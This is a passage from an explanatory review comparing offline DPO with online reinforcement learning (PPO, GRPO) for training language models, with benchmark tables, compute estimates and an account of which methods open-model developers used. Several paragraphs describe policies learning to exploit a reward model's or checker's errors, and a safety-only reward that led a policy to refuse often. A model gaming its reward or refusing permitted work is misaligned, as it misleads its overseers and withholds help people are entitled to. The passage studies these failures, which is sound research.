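| OffSeeker 8B, fine-tuning only | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| OffSeeker 8B, with DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
| WebExplorer 8B, with online RL | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
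| WebSailor-v2 30B, fine-tuning only | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 | | |
| WebSailor-v2 30B, with online RL | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 30.6 | | |

OffSeeker leads WebExplorer on three benchmarks and trails it on three, so an offline agent can compete with an online one of the same size. But the two agents had different training data, and the results don't rule out a benefit from online training. DPO improved OffSeeker by 1 to 4 points, while online reinforcement learning improved WebSailor-v2 by 7 to 16. For the 9-billion-parameter DeepDive agent, however, online training changed the scores on three benchmarks by only −0.6, 0.7 and 3 points.

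Zhou and colleagues list the search fees for offline training as zero, but this excludes the searches needed to record the data. Their tasks took about 11 tool calls each. If every call was a search at the paper's price of $1 per thousand, the 33,000 recordings would have cost around $370, about as much as the GRPO trial. Anyone can now train on the published recordings without paying for those searches again.

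### What a fixed dataset is good for

Reusing a fixed dataset takes little compute and makes experiments easier to repeat. Two offline runs with different losses train on identical pairs, so any difference between them comes from the losses or from chance in training. The models in two online runs generate different responses after the first update, so they then train on different data. If the model is an agent that searches the web, the same query can also return different pages a month later. A developer can read a fixed dataset before training on it and remove duplicates, wrong labels or unsafe answers. With online training, the developer can inspect the data only during the run or in the logs afterwards.

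Training on a fixed dataset also prevents the policy from learning to exploit a reward model's errors, because no reward model scores its new answers. Suppose a reward model overrates answers with headings, and 5% of the policy's answers have them. In about 10% of random pairs, exactly one response has headings, and the bias can change which response is labeled better. That share stays the same in a fixed dataset. In an online run, the policy learns to use more headings, and once half of its answers have them, the bias can affect half of all new pairs. Because fresh samples reflect the policy's current behavior, they reveal its new mistakes but can also increase the effect of the reward model's errors.

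Offline DPO also learns whatever biases its labels contain, and Rafailov and colleagues found that it over-optimises too. But the developer can measure the scorer's accuracy on a fixed set of responses once, whereas a live scorer is used on new responses that didn't exist when it was last checked. Training on a narrow live reward can also harm performance on other tasks. When the Meta team trained with online DPO on chat alone, accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and maths together raised it to 57.3%, with chat scores at least as high as before, so adding a second source of reward solved the problem in that case without a return to fixed data.

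## Direct comparisons of quality

In the two main side-by-side studies, both from 2024, PPO usually produced better models than DPO. Its lead averaged 0.7 points across a broad set of benchmarks, but it was much larger on competitive programming, where test cases supplied the reward. PPO trained for far longer in both studies, and most of the models date from 2023. Newer comparisons mostly use GRPO instead of PPO.

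### Competitive programming

Xu and colleagues found the largest gap on CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems. They trained CodeLlama-34B and had it write 1,000 programs for each problem. From those that passed the example tests in the problem statement, they ran ten on hidden tests and counted the problem as solved if any of the ten passed.

| Training | Validation set | Test set |
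|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.3% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 19.7% | 22.4% |

The test set has 165 problems, so PPO solved about 12 more than supervised fine-tuning did. PPO also beat AlphaCode, an earlier system with 41 billion parameters, which scored 16.4%.

DPO's 0% comes from a run that broke down, so it doesn't measure how well a working DPO model would program. The preference pairs were correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, written by competitors, so they didn't look much like the model's own output. PPO learned from the model's own programs. Iterative DPO also trained on new samples but still scored far below supervised fine-tuning.

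On APPS, the other set of programming problems, the result depended on model size. The table shows the share of introductory problems that each model solved in five attempts.

| Training | 7B | 13B | 34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.0% | 33.7% | 38.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 20.9% | 33.0% | 34.2% |
| PPO | 29.4% | 36.4% | 44.4% |

At 7 billion parameters, PPO scored slightly below supervised fine-tuning on all three difficulty levels. It did better than supervised fine-tuning at 13 billion, and by a wider margin at 34 billion. This is probably because PPO can only reinforce correct programs that the model already writes occasionally, and a small model rarely writes one.

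Iterative DPO made the model worse at every size, even though its pairs were labelled almost perfectly using test cases. The way Xu and colleagues built the pairs may explain this. They sampled five programs per problem, and if none was correct, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response. On hard problems, the chosen program was therefore written by a person and the rejected one by the model. DPO can reduce its loss on such a pair by favouring the human's coding style, without learning about correctness. The maths experiments in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* skipped any problem for which the model hadn't produced both a correct and an incorrect answer, and online DPO performed about as well as GRPO in those experiments.

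DPO also depended much more than PPO on the starting model. When Xu and colleagues started from the pre-trained CodeLlama-13B, without supervised fine-tuning, DPO solved 0.24% of all APPS problems and PPO solved 13.8%. When they started from the fine-tuned model, DPO solved 12.8% and PPO 15.1%. DPO added almost nothing to the fine-tuned model, which solved about 12.7% on its own (the average of its scores at three difficulty levels, weighted by the number of problems at each).

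### Dialogue

The gap was smaller on Anthropic's dialogues, for which Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B. They used GPT-4 to compare the two models' responses to 100 prompts. They showed it each pair in both orders and counted a tie if its two judgments disagreed. Human raters also compared the models, with four people judging each pair.

| Comparison | Judge | PPO wins | Ties | DPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
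| PPO and DPO | GPT-4 | 42 | 28 | 30 |
| PPO and DPO | people | 45 | 26 | 29 |
| PPO and iterative DPO | GPT-4 | 36 | 36 | 28 |
| PPO and iterative DPO | people | 38 | 29 | 33 |

A result of 42 wins to 30 on only 100 prompts is weak evidence, because two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The human raters preferred the same model, which adds some support, though they agreed with GPT-4 on only about 60% of the comparisons.

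Both methods clearly improved on supervised fine-tuning. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO beat the fine-tuned model 58 to 13 and DPO beat it 53 to 16, so DPO achieved most of PPO's improvement. Iterative DPO scored 0.678 on the separate reward model used to evaluate the dialogues, which closed a little over 60% of the gap between DPO (0.611) and PPO (0.718).

### The safety experiments

Xu and colleagues also used SafeRLHF, a dataset in which labellers marked which of two responses was more helpful, which was safer, and whether each was safe. They combined these labels into one preference by choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise.

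They began with Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. In the table, helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, the model that the dataset's creators released, so a positive score means more helpful than Beaver. Two evaluation models that were not used in training produced the scores.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca model, before preference training | −2.62 | 41.6% |
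| DPO from the Alpaca model | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after further fine-tuning on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, first round | −3.22 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, second round | −3.27 | 99.7% |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 1.69 | 99.5% |
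| PPO after further fine-tuning on safe responses | 4.47 | 99.6% |

Fine-tuning on safe responses from the dataset moved the starting model closer to the preference data, and DPO's safety rate rose by 16 points. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it by another 9 points. The chosen response in such a pair is only the less harmful one, but DPO still raises its probability relative to the other response. Removing pairs in which both responses were safe raised the safety rate to 95.8% but made the model much less helpful, because those were the only pairs labelled by helpfulness.

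For iterative DPO, a learned reward model labelled the new responses. By the second round, iterative DPO matched PPO on safety, but its helpfulness stayed far below PPO's and below even the Alpaca model's.

PPO needed none of this work on the data, and filtering could hurt it. Removing the pairs of two unsafe responses raised its helpfulness to 5.88 but lowered its safety rate to 92.6%. Removing the pairs of two safe responses as well reduced helpfulness to −8.04, with a safety rate of 94.9%. The reward model then learned only about safety, and because refusing to answer is always safe, the policy often refused. On this filtered dataset DPO did better than PPO on both measures, an exception to the paper's claim that PPO wins in all cases. The comparison isn't quite even, though, since the PPO runs apparently started from the Alpaca model and the DPO runs from the model with further fine-tuning.

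The choice of DPO run also affects the paper's main SafeRLHF comparison. Xu and colleagues compared PPO on the full dataset with DPO on the most heavily filtered one, and concluded that PPO's responses were more helpful. The DPO run with lighter filtering scored higher on helpfulness than that PPO run (2.46 against 1.69), but nearly a fifth of its responses were unsafe. PPO produced a model that was both safe and helpful from either starting model, which no DPO run did.

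### The same labels on five datasets

Ivison and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and trained it with DPO on a dataset's preference pairs. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs and used the same prompts. They averaged scores across six categories covering 11 benchmarks. The starting model averaged 56.8.

| Dataset | Source of the data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
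|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | votes on web answers | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | volunteers | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | paid labellers | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | language models | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | language models | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. The paper reports the difference as statistically significant, and a test on the five averages alone gives a p-value of about 0.04. However, each figure seems to come from a single training run, and runs may vary by nearly as much as PPO's average lead. In a later test of training speed, a PPO run on UltraFeedback that the paper describes as having the same setup averaged 61.7 instead of 62.2.

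The choice of data mattered more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Training with DPO on UltraFeedback raised the starting model's score by 4.2 points, while training on StackExchange lowered it slightly. Across the 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues tried with DPO, average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. A team with a mediocre dataset would therefore gain more by finding a better one than by switching from DPO to PPO.

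Raheja and Pochhi write that coverage theory explains why PPO beats DPO when the preference data lack diversity. These results don't fit that explanation very well, because PPO's lead was as large on UltraFeedback as on any other dataset, even though UltraFeedback has prompts from several sources and responses from 17 models.

Ivison and colleagues repeated the UltraFeedback experiment with Llama 3 8B. The fine-tuned model averaged 61.3, DPO 64.1 and PPO 64.9, or 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. PPO also scored higher than DPO in all their other comparisons, so they almost certainly made a slip in Section 4 when they described these runs as showing the usual trend of "DPO performing better than PPO".

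### Unequal compute

Neither study gave the two methods equal compute. Xu and colleagues trained DPO for two epochs on dialogue and safety and one on code. They trained PPO for five epochs on dialogue and safety and 16 on code, and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data. If an epoch is one pass over the prompts, then by the earlier pass counts PPO used about four times as much arithmetic per prompt as DPO on dialogue and about 20 times as much on code. They stopped DPO after one epoch on code because the model was already deteriorating, so longer training wouldn't necessarily have helped it. But PPO had many more chances to produce a good checkpoint.

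Ivison and colleagues report training times, though they didn't measure total compute. PPO on UltraFeedback took three days, plus roughly 10 hours for the reward model, and DPO took 9 hours. That is about nine times as long for a gain of 1.2 points, assuming that all the runs used the same number of chips, which the paper doesn't specify for DPO.

The faster PPO run described earlier, which took 12 hours, is closer to an equal-time comparison, although PPO still took more time in total because of the reward model. It averaged 61.1, compared with 61.0 for DPO. Most of PPO's lead on UltraFeedback therefore disappeared when it was run without its slowest sampling method, which also provides the freshest samples. However, scores differed by 0.5 between runs, so a single result is limited evidence.

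An equal-compute comparison also depends on how compute is measured. By the pass counts given earlier, DPO did more arithmetic than PPO in this study, so matching arithmetic would favour PPO, while matching GPU time would favour DPO.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), which compares PPO with GRPO, shows one way to count compute carefully. It adds up the GPU time spent generating responses, training the policy, training the value model and copying weights to the sampler. For tasks in which an agent works in a computer terminal, it calculates every run's generation time at the same measured rate of 1,583 tokens per second on each H100, so that smoother-running software doesn't make one method appear to need less GPU time. The count leaves out value pretraining, which took about half a GPU-hour in maths but about 50 GPU-hours in the terminal tasks.

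A limited search found no study that compares DPO and PPO at equal total compute, although one may exist.

### Reward models, tuning and judges

PPO's results also depend on its reward model, which DPO doesn't need. Ivison and colleagues trained four reward models, with 13 or 70 billion parameters, on either UltraFeedback alone or a mixture of datasets. They tested each by using it to pick the best of 16 responses from the starting model, and on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model ranks pairs of responses correctly.

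| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from picking the best of 16 | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 61.8 |

The reward model that did best on RewardBench produced the worst policy. The largest gain in picking responses was 4.5 points, but it shrank to 0.6 points after PPO. All four PPO policies still beat DPO's 61.0. With unlabelled maths and programming prompts added, the four averages ranged from 60.9 to 62.4, the lowest just below DPO. With Llama 3, the extra prompts cut PPO's average from 65.8 to 58.9, below the fine-tuned model's average. PPO therefore involves more choices than DPO that can improve or worsen its results.

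Better-tuned baselines might shrink the gap between DPO and PPO. Xu and colleagues showed that PPO can perform badly without a few implementation changes, but they kept DPO's learning rate at $10^{-6}$ in every experiment. Ivison and colleagues searched over settings for both methods and found a much smaller difference. They also used different tasks, so the smaller difference can't be attributed to tuning alone.

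Automatic judges are a further weakness. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and also judges AlpacaEval, so the benchmark favours whichever method better fits GPT-4's preferences. The measured improvement also depends on which model is the judge. In the chat experiments from *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, online DPO gained 56 points on AlpacaEval 2 with an older version of GPT-4 as judge, but fewer than 40 with GPT-4o. Both judges still ranked offline DPO below the semi-online and online methods.

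### Newer models

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) ran several methods in one codebase on Qwen 2.5 models. The training problems were grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, and DPO's preference pairs came from the model's own answers. SGRPO, a variant of GRPO, had the best results of the online methods. The codebase supports PPO, but Li reports no PPO results in the main comparison.

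| Accuracy on GSM8K, % | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run |

Online training did not always give a better result. SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters but lost to it by 1.5 at 0.5 billion. Two other GRPO variants did badly at 1.5 billion. One reached 39.6% after an epoch and the other 5.2%, far below the untrained model.

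Formatting probably explains part of SGRPO's lead. The study counts a GSM8K answer as correct only if it is in an exact format. An untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under this rule but 62.9% with more flexible answer matching. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, five methods including SGRPO scored within 0.54 points of one another at 1.5 billion parameters. With 5,000 problems, one standard error is about 0.6 points, so the differences were too small for the benchmark to distinguish the methods. Li concludes that the choice of method matters mainly on tasks close to the training data.

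The same study tried 19 variations on the DPO loss and found none significantly better than the original. A stronger DPO baseline is more likely to come from better data or settings than from a new loss.

*Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) compares DPO with PPO directly, but under differentially private training, which adds noise to the updates so that nobody can work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a privacy budget of 3 (smaller budgets mean more noise), DPO reached a reward of 1.881 and PPO 1.845. DPO's lead persisted at other budgets and became clearer with stricter privacy, but it was small. Replacing the Llama model with the much older GPT-2 lowered DPO's reward by 0.46, about 13 times the 0.036 gap between DPO and PPO. The result may not carry over to ordinary training,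 which doesn't add this noise.

### Differences by task

The averages of Ivison and colleagues hide large differences between categories. Each figure here is PPO's score minus DPO's.

| Dataset | Coding | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | +4.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 |
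| Anthropic's dialogues | +1.7 | +1.0 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Nectar | +6.6 | +5.4 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.8 | +1.1 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 |
| Average | +2.9 | +1.3 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 |

PPO has a modest advantage in chat style, though it depends on the test. PPO scored 3.4 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but the two were level on overall instruction following, a category that also includes a test with checkable requirements such as a minimum word count. With Llama 3, PPO led that category by 5.6 points. A team that mainly wants a pleasant chatbot can expect to get most of the benefit by using DPO with good data.

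PPO's average safety lead of 2.3 points over DPO comes entirely from Chatbot Arena. Volunteers there often preferred toxic answers, and training lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO scored an average of 0.2 points lower than DPO. PPO's strengths in the SafeRLHF experiments were keeping the model helpful while making it safe, and handling a starting model that was poorly matched to the preference labels. There is little evidence that PPO produces a safer model than DPO when the labels already fit the goal and the starting model.

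The comparison is less settled for mathematics. PPO's lead in reasoning comes largely from the Nectar dataset, where DPO lowered the score and PPO raised it. Ivison and colleagues found that their PPO models worked through problems step by step far more often than their DPO models, even without examples of such reasoning in the prompt. PPO can also train on unlabelled problems. With prompts from the GSM8K training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46% to 62%, compared with 58% when the prompts came from UltraFeedback. Offline DPO can't use such prompts until someone has sampled and labelled answers to them. When a program checks the answers and DPO trains on fresh samples, there is no clear gap between DPO and GRPO, but none of these studies tested PPO under the same conditions.

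PPO's strongest results are in coding. Over the five datasets, PPO raised the coding score by an average of 1.3 points and DPO lowered it by 1.6, so more than half of PPO's 2.9-point lead comes from DPO's decline. With Llama 3, both methods scored slightly below the fine-tuned model on coding, and PPO's lead nearly disappeared. The lead is much larger in the programming results of Xu and colleagues, which come from the conditions that suit PPO best: a large model, a reward from real tests, and many passes over the problems.

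## Which method academic alignment researchers used, and why

From late 2023 to the end of 2024, the developers of many of the best-known open models used DPO for preference training, while OpenAI and Anthropic used PPO for ChatGPT and Claude. Xu and colleagues noted in 2024 that the strongest results on academic benchmarks nonetheless often came from DPO. Since 2025, GRPO has become a common online method in research papers, and several open models go through DPO first and online training afterwards. DPO's low compute requirements explain only part of this pattern, because companies with plenty of GPUs also chose DPO, and academics later adopted GRPO even though it has to sample responses during training.

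### What the developers of open models used

When Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open-source code, and most open models considered aligned had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. This account of the period comes from a lecture by Lambert, who worked on several of the models below. DPO didn't catch on immediately, because people didn't find data and settings that worked until the autumn. Zephyr-Beta, from Hugging Face, and Tülu 2, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, then drew many other groups to the method.

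| Model | Year | Developer | Training after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | OpenAI | PPO |
| Zephyr-Beta | 2023 | Hugging Face | DPO |
| Tülu 2 | 2023 | Allen Institute for AI, University of Washington | DPO |
| Mixtral-Instruct | 2023 | Mistral AI | DPO |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Meta | DPO, in several rounds |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | Allen Institute for AI, University of Washington | DPO, then PPO with verifiable rewards |
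| SmolLM 3 | 2025 | Hugging Face | DPO on reasoning traces |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | Allen Institute for AI | DPO on reasoning traces, then online training with verifiable rewards |
| LFM2 | 2025 | Liquid AI | DPO on partly fresh samples, then online training with verifiable rewards |

Most of these developers are companies. Only the Allen Institute, a non-profit that works closely with the University of Washington, resembles an academic group. Xu and colleagues cite just two sources for DPO's strong academic results, the DPO paper itself and the company Mistral AI. The divide in 2023 and 2024 therefore seems to have been less between universities and industry than between groups that published their models and companies that kept them closed. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the period similarly, with open groups releasing more models and closed labs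 running longer, multi-stage pipelines.

### Counts of models and papers

No good count of academic papers by training method seems to exist. The nearest substitute is a count of models on Hugging Face, where most open models are published and uploaders can tag each one with its training method.

| Count | Figure | Date | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tagged "dpo" | 2,044 | May 2024 | includes many copies |
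| Models tagged "RLHF" | 320 | probably mid-2024 | overlaps with DPO |
| Models tagged "GRPO" | 91 | April 2025 | misses other spellings |
| Public models trained with TRL | over 130,000 | March 2026 | not split by method |

These figures are weak evidence of which methods researchers used. Of the first 30 models listed under "dpo", eight were compressed copies of other models, and three of those were copies of the same one. The "RLHF" list includes a model with DPO in its name, because many people use "RLHF" to mean any training on preferences. The "GRPO" list dates from about three months after DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made GRPO famous, so 91 against 2,044 isn't a fair comparison. The last figure comes from qgallouedec, a maintainer of the TRL library, and includes models that had only supervised fine-tuning.

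A single experiment can also inflate counts of models trained by reinforcement learning by adding many nearly identical ones. In Gensyn's *rl swarm*, for example, volunteers train small open models together on maths, logic and programming problems, and each volunteer's computer can upload its own weights to Hugging Face after a session.

Download counts are no better as evidence of which method researchers used. In Hugging Face's comparison of training libraries, TRL had 3 million downloads a month and LLaMA-Factory had 25,600, yet LLaMA-Factory had 69,000 GitHub stars, nearly four times as many as TRL. One of these measures must be a poor guide to how many people use a library, and neither shows which method they run.

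TRL collects usage data that could help. Each time someone starts a trainer, TRL reports which trainer it is, the GPU model and roughly how many GPUs are in use, according to Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection*. That page gives no totals, and even published totals would miss people who turn the reporting off or run online training in another library.

Surveys of the literature are more informative about papers, though none of them takes a representative sample of the field. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts well over a hundred works by what they change: the data, the learning set-up, the constraint on drift, or properties of the resulting model such as its tendency to write long answers. It doesn't count papers on PPO, so it shows that DPO was an active research topic but not what share of alignment research used it. Many of the works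 also proposed new versions of DPO, which is evidence that researchers liked to study the method, not that they chose it as a tool to study something else.

*LLM Post-Training* (2025) lists prominent models with their training methods. It gives DPO for models from Meta, Alibaba, Microsoft, Nvidia and Nous Research, PPO for models from OpenAI, Reka and DeepMind, and GRPO for DeepSeek's. For several Google models it gives only "RLHF", without an algorithm. The list has at least one error, since it marks Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model as closed although Nvidia published the weights. It is still useful because several of the companies listed under DPO could easily have afforded PPO.

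### Three documented choices

Ivison and colleagues concluded that PPO was the better method but used DPO for most of their runs. They used DPO to compare 14 preference datasets and PPO to compare only five. They also cut down the larger datasets when comparing the two methods, citing limited computing resources. If every dataset had taken as long as UltraFeedback, 14 consecutive runs would have taken about five days with DPO and nearly seven weeks with PPO, including training the reward models.

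*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), a study of whether training narrows a model to one default viewpoint, trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so it needed no GPUs of its own for DPO. Each run used 219 questions with the answer options in both orders, which made 438 preference pairs, or 1,314 training examples over three passes. The weights of GPT-4.1 mini are not public, so outside researchers can train it only with the methods that OpenAI offers. The study also used reinforcement learning against a reward model, but on Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download.

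Some academic groups could run PPO, and *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* used it as a research tool on four H100s. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, a study of information extraction from text rather than alignment, ran DPO on a single H100 with TRL. For GRPO it needed several H100s and a second library, EasyR1, so the group had to learn and maintain two sets of software to run both methods. An alignment group would face the same increase in hardware and software.

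### Why DPO was the easier choice

Liu and colleagues attribute DPO's popularity to its "theoretical elegance and computational efficiency". That is plausible, but they didn't ask researchers why they chose it. A limited search found no survey that asked academics which GPUs they had and which method they used. The explanations below are therefore inferred from the order of events and from who adopted which method.

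GPU access mattered most for studies with many runs. A group with four H100s could train one 7-billion-parameter model with PPO, but a study of preference data may need 20 models, each trained on a slightly different dataset. LoRA narrows the memory gap between PPO and DPO, but PPO still has to generate text during training, so a group can run fewer experiments per month with it.

The availability of ready-made software can't alone explain which method researchers chose. TRL had offered PPO for about three years when DPO appeared, yet groups still had trouble reproducing RLHF. A more likely reason is that a PPO run could complete normally and still produce a bad model, as Xu and colleagues' baseline did on programming problems. A doctoral student who gets a bad model from PPO has to check the reward model, the value model, the sampler and a dozen settings, while DPO leaves fewer things to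 check.

The availability of data best explains when researchers took up DPO. The DPO loss was public from May 2023, and GPUs didn't become much easier to get between May and October, but groups found suitable preference data in that time. According to Lambert, UltraFeedback was the first prominent open set of preferences labelled by a language model, and it helped start the wave of DPO models. Good pairs also turned out to be useful in small numbers. In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, DPO reached an average score of 58.0 with HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs and 58.1 with 158,530 of Anthropic's dialogues.

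UltraFeedback would have worked for PPO too, since reward models train on the same kind of preference pairs. Its availability explains why preference training became popular in open models in late 2023, but not why people chose DPO. They may have done so to avoid training a reward model. Few good reward models were available to download, and a group that trained its own couldn't reliably tell whether it was good enough, because benchmark scores were a poor guide to the policy it would produce.

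Benchmarks also favoured DPO, which takes less compute than PPO, or at least didn't put it at a disadvantage. Across their 14 datasets, Ivison and colleagues found that DPO most improved instruction following and truthfulness, by more than 8 points in the best cases. They conclude that training on the available preference data mainly improves chat and style. Chat benchmarks such as AlpacaEval were prominent at the time, and the largest Tülu 2 model, trained with DPO, had achieved the top results for open models on them. PPO's advantage was largest in programming, which mattered less for a paper about a helpful chatbot.

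DPO was also easy to write papers about. Many of its variants change one line of the loss, and a group can test a new one in a day on the same preference pairs that other groups use. Lambert compares the excitement about DPO methods in 2024 to that about reinforcement learning in 2025 and tool use in 2026. He also says that the algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data. Li found no variant that clearly beat the original loss, which supports Lambert's claim.

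### Llama 3 as a test

Academics probably didn't use DPO only because they lacked the compute for PPO, since Meta also chose DPO despite having tens of thousands of GPUs. Meta had used PPO for Llama 2 but switched to DPO for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. According to Meta's report on Llama 3, its developers also tried PPO, but DPO needed less compute at large scale and performed better, especially on tests of instruction following.

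Lack of money therefore can't be the whole explanation, but compute still mattered to Meta. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a value model as large as the 405-billion-parameter policy would take another 6.5 TB of memory, more than 80 H100s can hold. Companies tend to train the largest model they can, so a method that needs half the memory is attractive to them too. Meta didn't lack a reward model either, since it had trained one and used it to pick the best of several responses for fine-tuning.

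Meta, however, used DPO differently from most academics. It ran six rounds of training and in each round collected new human preferences on responses from its latest models. A university group that downloaded UltraFeedback trained on a fixed set of responses from other models. Llama 3 is therefore good evidence that DPO can produce a strong model when the data stay close to the policy, but weaker evidence that Meta would have chosen offline DPO on a public dataset.

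Meta's result also conflicts with the two main academic comparisons, in which PPO usually did better. The fresh data or the size of the model may explain the difference, or Meta may have tuned its PPO less thoroughly. Meta didn't publish its PPO results in enough detail to tell.

### The spread of GRPO

GRPO spread among academics even though it needs sampling software and far more GPU time than DPO. This is a second piece of evidence that academics were not simply unable to train online.

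GRPO spread in at least some fields. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) reviews papers on agents that search the web and write up what they find. Most of the recent ones used GRPO, a smaller group used PPO, and a few used REINFORCE or its variant REINFORCE++. Papers comparing GRPO with PPO generally found that GRPO was simpler and converged in fewer updates, while PPO was more stable when rewards were noisy and came only after many steps. The two often reached comparable final rewards, and here too researchers mostly chose the simpler method.

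Besta and colleagues attribute GRPO's popularity in reasoning systems largely to its lack of a value model, which saves memory and simplifies large-scale sampling. But the timing suggests that this advantage wasn't enough to win over academics. GRPO and RLOO, which also has no value model, both date from early 2024. Ahmadian and colleagues reported that year that RLOO beat both PPO and DPO on dialogue and summaries, yet academics didn't abandon DPO for it, even though fast sampling libraries and LoRA were also available by then.

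The wave began after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 and showed that online training with automatically checked answers could greatly improve a model's reasoning. Early imitators often put "R1" in their titles. The first entry in Hugging Face's list of GRPO models, Text2Graph-R1, dates from the end of that month.

A small group that can check maths answers with a short program no longer has to collect preferences, train a reward model, or worry that the policy is exploiting that model. The policy can still exploit a badly written checker, but a checker is easier to inspect and fix than a reward model. In its announcement of TRL 1.0, Hugging Face describes this as a return of sampling without the learned reward model that PPO libraries had been built around.

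Small models also made online training easier. Text2Graph-R1 has half a billion parameters, and Li's comparison ran GRPO variants on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. At that size, one or two GPUs can generate several rollouts per prompt. Maths accuracy is also easy to measure without a judge.

Researchers most likely chose by weighing the resources online training required against the gains they expected from it. For chat in 2024, PPO performed slightly better than DPO but took much longer to train and had a good chance of failing. For reasoning in 2025, online training seemed able to produce abilities that a fixed set of pairs could not, and GRPO had reduced the resources it needed. The Meta team's maths experiments with offline and online training suggest that this expectation was roughly right.

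### DPO in 2026

Researchers now use GRPO for much of what they once used PPO for, and they still use DPO. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting which data a model was trained on, describes supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the usual parts of post-training, and uses GRPO as its example of reinforcement learning. TRL's stable trainers include DPO and GRPO but not PPO.

Lambert cites Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, LFM2 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 as recent examples of DPO's role. Nemotron 3 combined the DPO loss with another offline loss in a single stage. The preference pairs used for training have also changed. For Olmo 3, the developers took the chosen responses from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected ones from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B. The idea is that a clear difference in quality between the responses matters more than their source. Nobody has to judge these pairs, because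 the developers assume the larger model's response is better.

Lambert hypothesizes that DPO now works best in training recipes that rely heavily on data from many other models. He thinks it produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most labs have the engineers to use methods that can produce better models. His hypothesis is hard to check because the leading companies no longer publish their full training methods, but it fits the measurements in earlier sections, where offline DPO usually gave a good part of the improvement in a fraction of the training time.

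In 2026, an academic group's practical choice of method depends mostly on the reward. If a program can check the answers, GRPO is usually feasible on a small model. If the goal is a matter of judgement, such as tone, honesty or a particular character, online training still needs a reward model or judge that stays accurate on new responses, whereas DPO needs only pairs of responses that show the desired difference.

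### Whether findings carry over between methods

It is an open question whether alignment findings from models trained with DPO also apply to models that companies trained online. A limited search found no study that tested this directly, for example by looking for the same internal mechanism in DPO-trained and PPO-trained versions of one model.

Ivison and colleagues ran both methods on five datasets, which allows a partial test. The table shows how much each score changed from the same starting model.

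| Dataset | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO | Truthfulness, DPO | Truthfulness, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | −2.1 | −0.9 | +0.8 | +1.3 | +1.9 | −0.8 |
| StackExchange | −0.1 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +1.3 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | +1.0 | +1.1 | −0.9 | +0.8 | +3.4 | +1.4 |
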